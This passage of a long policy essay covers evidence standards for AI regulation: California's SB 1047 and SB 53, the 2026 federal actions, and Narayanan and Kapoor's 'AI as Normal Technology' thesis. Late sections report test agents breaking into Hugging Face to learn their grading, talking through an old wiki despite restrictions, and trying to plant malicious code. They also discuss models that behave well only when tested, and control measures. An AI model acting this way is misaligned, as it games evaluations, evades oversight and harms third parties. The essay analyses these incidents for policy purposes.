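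In the statement of interests at the end of the article, ten of the 20 authors declared outside positions, and eight of those ten had ties to technology companies. Li is at World Labs, an AI company. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton works part-time for Meta, Yejin Choi of Stanford is a consultant to the chipmaker Nvidia, and Ion Stoica of Berkeley is executive chairman of Databricks and Anyscale. The 2024 statement listed only research affiliations, which is relevant to critics' charge of undisclosed industry ties.

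### SB 1047 and its ban on risky releases

The bill before Governor Newsom in September 2024 was SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

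The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

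The strictest clause prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. This was substantive regulation, but milder than a licence, because the developer would have made the first judgement and the state's attorney general could have challenged it in court.

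SB 1047 also had a marginal-risk test, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill therefore used the comparison that the Stanford and Princeton researchers recommended, but it imposed duties before anyone had the results of that comparison.

### Fei-Fei Li's objections

The best-known academic attack on SB 1047 was Li (2024), an opinion piece that Fortune published on 6 August. Li argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, damage open-source software and cripple academic research. She called its compute and cost threshold arbitrary and complained that it ignored bias and deepfakes. Her case was about the harm the law would do, and she did not argue that the evidence for catastrophic risk was too weak.

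Some of those burdens look smaller in the bill that reached the governor. Li warned that a mandatory "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on models someone might delete, but the shutdown duty applied only to training and to copies the developer controlled, so it did not cover weights on someone else's machine. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off customers, but only those using enough computing power to train a covered model.

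Li's point about liability was stronger. A developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified copies of it would cause critical harm. Since the developer of an open model cannot control what people do with the weights, a cautious company might have stopped publishing its largest models. Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, so universities would have suffered mainly by losing models to study, or later if they got the money to train much larger models themselves.

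Nine days later, Yoshua Bengio defended the bill in Fortune (2024) as a "positive and reasonable step" that would encourage safety research. Bengio and Li are both leading computer scientists, so the governor could not settle the matter by deferring to experts.

### The veto

In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would hold basic tasks to the same strict standards as critical decisions.

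Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he refused to accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and wrote that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Since a trajectory analysis is a forecast, he was asking for something less than proof of harm, and closer to what the bill's supporters thought they already had.

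He did not apply the same standard to his own objections. He said small models might become as dangerous as large ones but offered no evidence that they would. If they did, the obvious remedy would be a law that covered more models. His objection about how people used AI had more support, since he had just signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

Wiener denied that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. In a press release from the California Senate, he said that leading AI experts had helped draft the bill and that AI companies admitted the risks were growing. He added that voluntary promises from industry are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

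### The expert report of 2025

Newsom announced that Li and other researchers would help California develop guardrails, starting with a science-based analysis of where frontier models were heading (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li led the work with Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Bommasani was again a lead writer, this time with Singer. The draft's reviewers included Bengio, Narayanan and Anderljung.

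*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was less cautious about evidence than the 2024 statement. It recommended that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, but it counted historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harms that had already happened. As an example, it pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

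They used the early internet to show the danger of delay. Its designers had built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers warned about poor security for years. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count connected machines. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its weaknesses were hard to remove. If AI develops in the same way, conclusive evidence may arrive only after the problem has become harder to fix.

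Tobacco offers a different lesson, that a high standard of evidence is risky when the companies facing regulation hold much of the evidence. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research agreed, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one mild line of warning on each packet. Bommasani and Singer's group did not accuse AI companies of behaving like the tobacco companies, but they wanted independent checks on AI companies' safety claims.

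The report also reviewed developments since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Google had said that an upcoming version of Gemini might be able to help significantly with serious cyberattacks. The report concluded that evidence had grown for both weapons risks and loss of control. Much of it came from the companies themselves, which had an incentive to play down their products' dangers but also some reason to advertise how powerful those products were.

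The report expressed uncertainty about whether the most extreme fears were justified, but said that if they were, doing nothing would be extremely harmful. Even so, its eight principles included no limit on what companies could build or release. The report favoured disclosure, outside evaluation, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. It took no position on any particular bill.

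### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) cites the report in its opening findings. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the later provisions, on incidents, penalties and whistleblowers.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
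|---|---|---|
| Models and companies | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost, plus some expensive modifications | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from certain causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
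| Before training | Security, a shutdown capability and a safety plan | No separate duties |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan that meets a duty of reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan; the company largely sets its own standards |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report that summarises the company's risk assessments |
| Use inside the company | Same assessment and ban as for release | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
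| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the company describes its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Operators of large computing clusters | Identify customers and be able to cut them off | No duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations, when a violation harms people or property or threatens public safety; damages also possible | $1 million per violation |
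| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Updating the rules | A state agency sets new thresholds, with approval from a nine-member board | A state department recommends new definitions to the legislature each year |
| Public computing cluster for research | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 is almost entirely process regulation. A company must explain how it deals with catastrophic risk and then do what it promised, but the law sets no limit on that risk. Its penalties are also far smaller than those in SB 1047. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first harmful violation and $30 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

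SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. Both bills exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere. Under SB 1047, the other source could be a smaller AI model that the bill did not cover, but SB 53 counts only sources other than foundation models. A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer under SB 53 by showing that a rival's chatbot would give the same one, which is the loophole that worries critics of shifting baselines.

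SB 53 is weaker as a source of evidence. SB 1047 would have required a company to report a theft of model weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or injury. Companies must report some cases of a model deceiving its developer before anyone is hurt, but the state will not learn of many other near misses, which are the evidence investigators would most want about a harm that has never happened.

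### Evidence, or cover for other motives?

Newsom was certainly under pressure. Fortune (2024) described a tech industry effort to defeat SB 1047 and noted that World Labs, the company of the bill's prominent opponent Li, had raised $230 million. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised her article the day after it appeared, in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Eight members of Congress urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that they sided with Li, but also that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat and might run against her daughter for it.

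None of this shows why Newsom acted as he did. Comparing his stated reasons with SB 53, which he later signed, is a better test. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and didn't consider whether people used them in high-risk settings, but both are also true of SB 53. SB 53 also keeps the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the 17 scholars thought had no solid evidence behind it. The legislature even admitted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. The biggest difference between the two bills was the burden they placed on companies.

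The sliding scale could explain that change. A disclosure law needs less evidence than a ban on releases, so Newsom could consistently reject one and sign the other. His own experts were also reporting stronger evidence of risk when he signed. But if the evidence had determined the content of the law, this stronger evidence should have made the bill tougher as it moved through the legislature, or at least left it unchanged.

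According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Dropping the audits went against the expert group's advice to have companies' claims verified. The group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small developers can build influential and risky models.

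In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted that caution to Wiener and argued that SB 53 should cover risky models from small companies. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and they used the experts' warning about publishing security flaws to argue for less disclosure. In the passages that the committee reproduced, they did not ask for the audits to be restored.

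The academic argument seems to have shaped the type of law California passed, while company pressure did more to determine its strength. The argument was also useful to opponents of regulation, intentionally or not. But it was not just an excuse for inaction, because Newsom commissioned a report that strengthened the case for regulation and then signed a law, SB 53, that several industry groups still opposed. Anthropic supported SB 53, and wrote that it relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill.

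### Washington acts first and explains later

The federal government did not follow this sequence in 2026. President Trump's voluntary early-access order of 2 June was close in spirit to the *Science* article, since early access lets officials test a model before its public release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the government was now running a licensing system in practice.

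Forcing a company to take a product off the market is highly committal, so the 2024 standard would demand strong evidence for it. Officials may have had that evidence, but outsiders have little way to judge, because the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The scholars had wanted governments to make companies more open and then regulate based on what everyone learned, but in this case the government imposed controls first and withheld information itself.

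Congress has been slower. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike SB 53, they would tie decisions about a particular model to evidence about that model.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act differ in whom they disadvantage when the evidence is unclear. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a company could probably proceed unless the government found a reason to stop it. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the company would have to wait while officials were unsure. This requirement reverses the burden of proof in the 2024 statement.

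The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see much of the information that the *Science* paper criticized as hidden. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep any rules that went further than the federal ones.

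## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

All three proposals in Congress would let officials block a frontier model before the public could use it. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should put most of their effort elsewhere. They think an AI model does little good or harm until people build it into products and change how they work, and that this takes long enough for companies, governments and users to steer the result. They have since clarified parts of the essay and taken back others.

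### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things when they write that AI is normal technology. First, they describe existing AI as a tool, not a humanlike mind. Second, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that people will stay in control of systems far more advanced than those of 2025. They think keeping control will require neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. Third, they recommend that societies treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies.

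The essay's prediction is hard to separate from its advice. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human and political choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people. A bad outcome would therefore not necessarily prove them wrong, because it might only mean that people had ignored their advice. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disputes their view of how fast AI will change the world.

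"AI as Normal Technology" also limits its claims. It describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities, which they distrust for risks of this kind. It sets out a worldview rather than answering objections point by point. They say they do not know what will come after the advanced AI they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. These limits matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, because a reader can agree that the most likely future is gradual and still want protection against a less likely, abrupt one.

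The guide was partly a response to readers who took "normal" to mean dull. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society as cars and social media did, in ways that nobody could predict from the technology alone. They point out that AI companions and chatbot-related delusions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not happened. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but thought it would not signal their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

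In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced the thesis to the causal claim that a long chain of events separates an increase in AI capability from its effects on society, and that people can intervene all along it. They called this "a very weak claim" and added that anyone who accepts it accepts the thesis. By the same logic, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept the thesis. But the claim is too weak to show that AI needs no unusual laws, so they need separate arguments about control and misuse.

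### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology passes through four stages, and that something different slows each one. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, and people and firms decide whether to adopt them. Finally, the technology spreads through society, a process called diffusion, which may require new workplaces, habits and laws.

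Invention can be very fast. Within a few hours, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because a car cannot learn by crashing thousands of times. Other products have to learn things that organisations never wrote down, and exam scores are a poor measure of that knowledge. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards remembering and applying legal knowledge, while drafting a good court filing takes judgement that is much harder to test.

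Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of them still ran on decades-old statistical methods.

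"AI as Normal Technology" uses the history of electricity to argue that AI will diffuse slowly. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little at first, and electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around the production line and retrained workers. For AI, the paper cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

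"AI as Normal Technology" therefore concludes that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that regulators will usually have time to respond. It gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute some of the slowness to regulation, including the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. This complicates using the history to argue against early regulation. A company often has to show that a medical device is safe before selling it, so precaution is part of what makes adoption gradual. The chain is a good reason to regulate particular uses of AI, but a weaker reason to leave the models themselves unregulated, especially if some people can cause harm without going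 through a hospital, court or regulated firm.

### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scale of intelligence that people who fear superintelligence often picture, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and future AI far above them. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank species along a single line, and that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for risk. Modern humans have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor care about how AI acting alone compares with people working with AI.

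A chess player with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves, because chess depends on fast calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks leave people with so little to add. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and keep people in charge of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

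Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control in two steps. AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and then it uses that power against human interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making a system want or do what its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene at the first step. They accept that capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they want to keep capability from turning into power by limiting what a system is allowed to access, monitoring it and keeping the ability to shut it off.

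The argument attributes the danger to the people who decide what an AI may do, rather than to the AI. This is useful because those people already exist and the law can regulate them. But it helps only if they are careful. A company that gives an AI agent its passwords to save time, for example, also gives it the power to use its capabilities.

### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to four kinds of risk. They assign the main responsibility for preventing accidents to the firms that build and deploy AI, and want safety regulation where the market doesn't give those firms enough reason to be careful.

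"AI as Normal Technology" defines an arms race as a contest in which rivals deploy AI with too little oversight because they fear falling behind. Similar races have happened in many industries, including American meatpacking and mining, where companies could leave workers and customers to suffer the harm from poor safety until regulators stepped in. The paper therefore recommends separate rules for each industry. It also argues that careless firms don't always win, citing the cautious Waymo, which outlasted Cruise in the self-driving car industry.

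Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument to countries by comparing AI with nuclear technology. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, because an accident at a plant mostly hurts people nearby, who then turn against it. Narayanan and Kapoor think civilian AI resembles nuclear power. Their essay leaves out military AI, where a race between governments is most plausible.

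Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training models to refuse requests can be the main defence against misuse, because a model often has no information about what a request is for. A criminal who wants to break into a company might ask a model to collect public information about an employee and then to write that person a friendly email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and a salesman might make both. The email provider, the browser and the employer's security staff have a better chance of detecting the attack, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there.

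Misalignment is the risk that worries Narayanan and Kapoor least. In a familiar thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent system to make paperclips and it destroys the world to obtain the materials. They reply that nobody would give a system so much power before it had proved reliable in less important work, and that a system that interpreted instructions so badly would fail early. The harder case is a system that recognises when it is being tested, behaves well during the test, and behaves differently in use. They regard this deception as an engineering problem, and expect defences against human attackers to work against a misaligned system too. Some surely would, since a bank's limit on transfers applies whether a thief or a piece of software makes the request. But the plan to extend trust gradually depends on tests that the system cannot recognise, and the essay gives little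 reason to be confident that developers will have them.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

The policy half of the thesis is that resilience is preferable to nonproliferation measures such as licences and bans on releasing weights. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor compared the two at length in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

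They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three features. It may be precautionary, restricting people because of harm that officials expect but have not seen. It may burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a criminal might misuse. And it may bypass the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. None of these features makes a policy wrong, but a policy with more of them needs a stronger justification.

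Applied to measures that governments have adopted, considered or discussed, the marks give mixed results:

| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people other than the wrongdoer? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's disclosure duties | Yes, but mildly | Yes | No |
| SB 1047's ban on risky releases | Yes | Yes | No |
| The MONITOR Act's approval requirement | Yes | Yes | No |
| The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 | Unclear, because officials have published so little | Yes, if the worry was misuse | Largely, since officials acted alone |
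| Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | Yes, but mildly | Yes, the sellers | No |

The last row is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because they recommend better screening of DNA orders as a way to build resilience. They write that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies, which is mostly true, but someone still has to pay for the screening. Its main advantage is that it stops a dangerous order whichever model the buyer used.

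They support their preference with three comparisons from history. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Even then, nonproliferation was only partly enforceable, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In their view, AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and rival states can match the best models within months.

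That claim about months has some independent support. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models trail those of the best closed models by only four to seven months. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not apply to them. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, since training a frontier model takes so many. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls on chips a modest measure, but a poor way to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can use it without repeating the training.

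Proponents of the normal-technology view cite encryption as a warning about the harm that restrictions can do. In the 1990s the US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that products include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and the government's own later decisions undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Had the restrictions lasted, they would have made everyone less safe. The comparison is a good one for AI that mainly helps defenders, but it fits less well for a model that finds flaws in other people's systems, because attackers can use those flaws to break in.

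The closest parallel is fuzzers and similar free tools, which have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because a company can test its own code more thoroughly than an outsider can. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why language models, which build on these tools, should need special restrictions when fuzzers did not. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. In the early years of the commercial internet, a 15-year-old could knock the biggest online shops and search engines offline, and they think government help might have reduced the damage. The parallel is incomplete, because a fuzzer only reports that a program crashed, and a skilled person must then turn the crash into an attack. An AI agent can attempt that work too, which gives the ability to people who never had the skill.

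None of the three cases quite settles what to do about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a counterexample, in which the United States accepted a lasting expansion of federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

They also worry about where restrictions would stop. For nonproliferation to work despite open models, a government would have to restrict access to their weights, then perhaps paid access to closed models, then the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would draw the line. This is a fair request, and supporters could answer it with a law that expires, or one that applies only to models above a measured level of ability.

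### Thompson's objection

The May essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI and agreed that the economic evidence fitted it. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose work AI had seemed likely to take. He then asked what would follow if the thesis were wrong. Cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or viruses, he wrote, whereas people who expect superintelligence think an AI that writes its own code could build a better AI, which would build a better one again.

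His stronger objection does not depend on superintelligence. As the Knight First Amendment Institute essay summarises it, Thompson accepts that AI changes the labour market slowly, but fears that it could quickly become dangerous in many fields, citing cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models develop new abilities that their developers did not plan or even notice. He thinks this makes AI abnormal and justifies extraordinary rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

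Narayanan and Kapoor concede the central point that attackers can cause harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". An attacker does not have to choose a product, train staff or satisfy regulators, as a hospital adopting AI must. Narayanan and Kapoor had hinted at this in the 2025 guide, where they explained that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap and that a reader could accept either one alone.

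The concession is bigger than it looks, because most of the essay's historical evidence, including the part readers have found most convincing, is about how fast organisations change and has no bearing on misuse. Factories took forty years to reorganise around electric motors, but that doesn't show that a criminal with a laptop will be slow to use AI. On misuse, the essay's case depends instead on the claims that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do and that society will build the defences.

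They are more justified in complaining that Thompson was vague about which restrictions he wanted. But they had to construct the alternative themselves, and they admit in a footnote that their analysis of it does not come from his specific proposals. So their essay makes a good case against a permanent and escalating system of control over research and publication, but offers much less against a short delay before a dangerous model goes on general sale. They write that restricting access might help in the short run, and they place voluntary government testing before release low on the scale of extraordinary measures because it gives defenders time to prepare.

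### Defences that governments have not built

Under the proposed resilience programme, governments and companies would use AI to look for weaknesses in the computers of schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, which cannot afford good security. Rewards for reporting flaws would cover more than technology companies' products. For biology, suppliers would screen DNA orders, officials would track dangerous materials, and trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find the gaps.

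Early warning is also part of this approach. In April 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 other researchers reported that an AI agent had built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store at their request. The agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. At that price a spammer could submit thousands of apps, so the researchers told Apple a month before they published. Apple got this warning without anyone having to restrict a model.

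Narayanan and Kapoor admit that government efforts on resilience are underwhelming. Resilience requires legislators to pass laws and find money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to act on what they learn. They write that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent at this set of tasks". Even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support, it had taken no concrete action by May 2026. Restrictions on AI companies are tempting by comparison because the president can impose them alone and the companies bear the cost.

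This admission weakens the argument, because a fair comparison would assume the same flawed government for both policies. Narayanan and Kapoor judge nonproliferation by how it would work in practice, with open models eroding it and officials demanding ever more power, but they judge resilience largely by how it could work if governments governed much better.

To illustrate such a comparison with invented numbers, suppose hospitals need 24 months to protect themselves against a new kind of AI attack, and open models can carry out the attack six months after the best closed model can.

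| Invented example | Closed model on general sale at once | Closed model shared only with defenders for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals need 24 months | 24 months of exposure | 18 months |
| A public programme cuts this to 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals wait for attacks, then need 24 months | 24 months | 24 months, starting later |

In this example resilience achieves more than restriction, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Halving the repair time saves 12 months, while holding back the model saves six. But the savings add together, so a good case for one policy is no reason to reject the other. The last row supports their warning that restriction alone only postpones the damage, because the delay does little good unless someone uses it to make repairs.

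Poor investment in resilience is therefore bad for both policies, and worst for a country that tries neither. The admission does not undermine their advice about where to spend money and political effort. It does weaken any use of the thesis to oppose temporary limits on the ground that better defences are available, since many hospitals and schools do not have them yet.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that a single breakthrough making powerful models cheap to train could suddenly defeat a nonproliferation policy and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared. This is right, and it is a reason to start work on resilience before anyone knows whether restrictions will last.

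### What the authors revised in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject of safety in September, after a series of incidents at AI companies. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents being tested got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to find out how the test would be graded. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and some attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

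In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also acknowledge that they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve at cyberattacks.

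The first of these corrections affects the central claim of the thesis. In 2025 they had restated that claim by writing that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, "not when it is developed". Nobody had deployed, bought or adopted the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so none of the slow steps in the chain could slow anything down. The chain still describes how AI changes an economy, but it no longer supports the general claim that the speed of development matters little for safety.

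Kapoor and Narayanan have also changed their view of control. The 2025 guide said that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. A year later, they write that control is "not a solved problem" and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it. They maintain that an extra dollar does more good when spent on control than on alignment, and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance because nobody used those methods, and their original argument had assumed that companies would.

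They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, along with research on control, usable tools and standards for how AI companies run themselves. Such liability fits their principles better than a ban on misuse-prone models would. In the May essay, restricting developers counted as extraordinary partly because a third party did the harm. When a company's own agent breaks into a website during a test, no third party did the harm, so holding the company responsible is ordinary.

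They also think part of the thesis has held up. They had predicted continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would become visible in mild forms before it could do serious damage. The agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is evidence for continuity, but the sample is biased because the public hears only about the agents that somebody caught. How far the pattern continues depends on whether detection improves as fast as the agents do.

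The other revision concerns AI that improves itself. The 2025 guide maintained that the thesis would hold even then, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, in laws, institutions and the time that experiments take. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework more conditionally, as correct and useful "unless and until" something breaks the pattern. He gave self-improving AI as the example, but added that he was not very worried about it.

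In November the two joined Rishi Bommasani, first author of the *Science* article on evidence-based policy, to found the non-profit Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They also criticise people who want to preserve every existing institution as it is, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

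One of STABL's first projects measures how close AI is to automating AI research. Its founders argue that most such tests use tasks with answers a computer can check, where AI has improved quickly, and that open-ended research is different. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The founders plan to repeat the trial regularly with better models. The results will matter to their own position, because Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a footnote to the 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

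## The reply that waiting for proof hides the risk

STABL's trials should show how well AI agents can do research, but each one measures a model that already exists. People who want governments to act sooner think the same problem affects nearly all evidence about AI. The technology changes quickly, its makers hold much of the information, and tests miss things. A lack of proof that models are dangerous may therefore be due more to limited investigation than to the models being safe.

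### Making the developer prove it

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made a widely cited case for early action in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. The 25 authors included Dawn Song, who signed the call for a "high evidentiary standard" four months later, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The group thought companies might build AI that outperforms people in many critical fields within this decade or the next. They argued that governments should prepare well before then because "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation".

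They did not calculate either cost, and the claim is much more plausible for some kinds of preparation than others. Hiring inspectors who end up with little to do wastes some public money, but halting a harmless model could waste billions and delay useful products. Bengio and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by separating the power to act from its use. They want governments to start building the capacity to license or halt development, and to write rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still support such rules.

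They depart most from the evidence-first position on the burden of proof. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because the model may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training.

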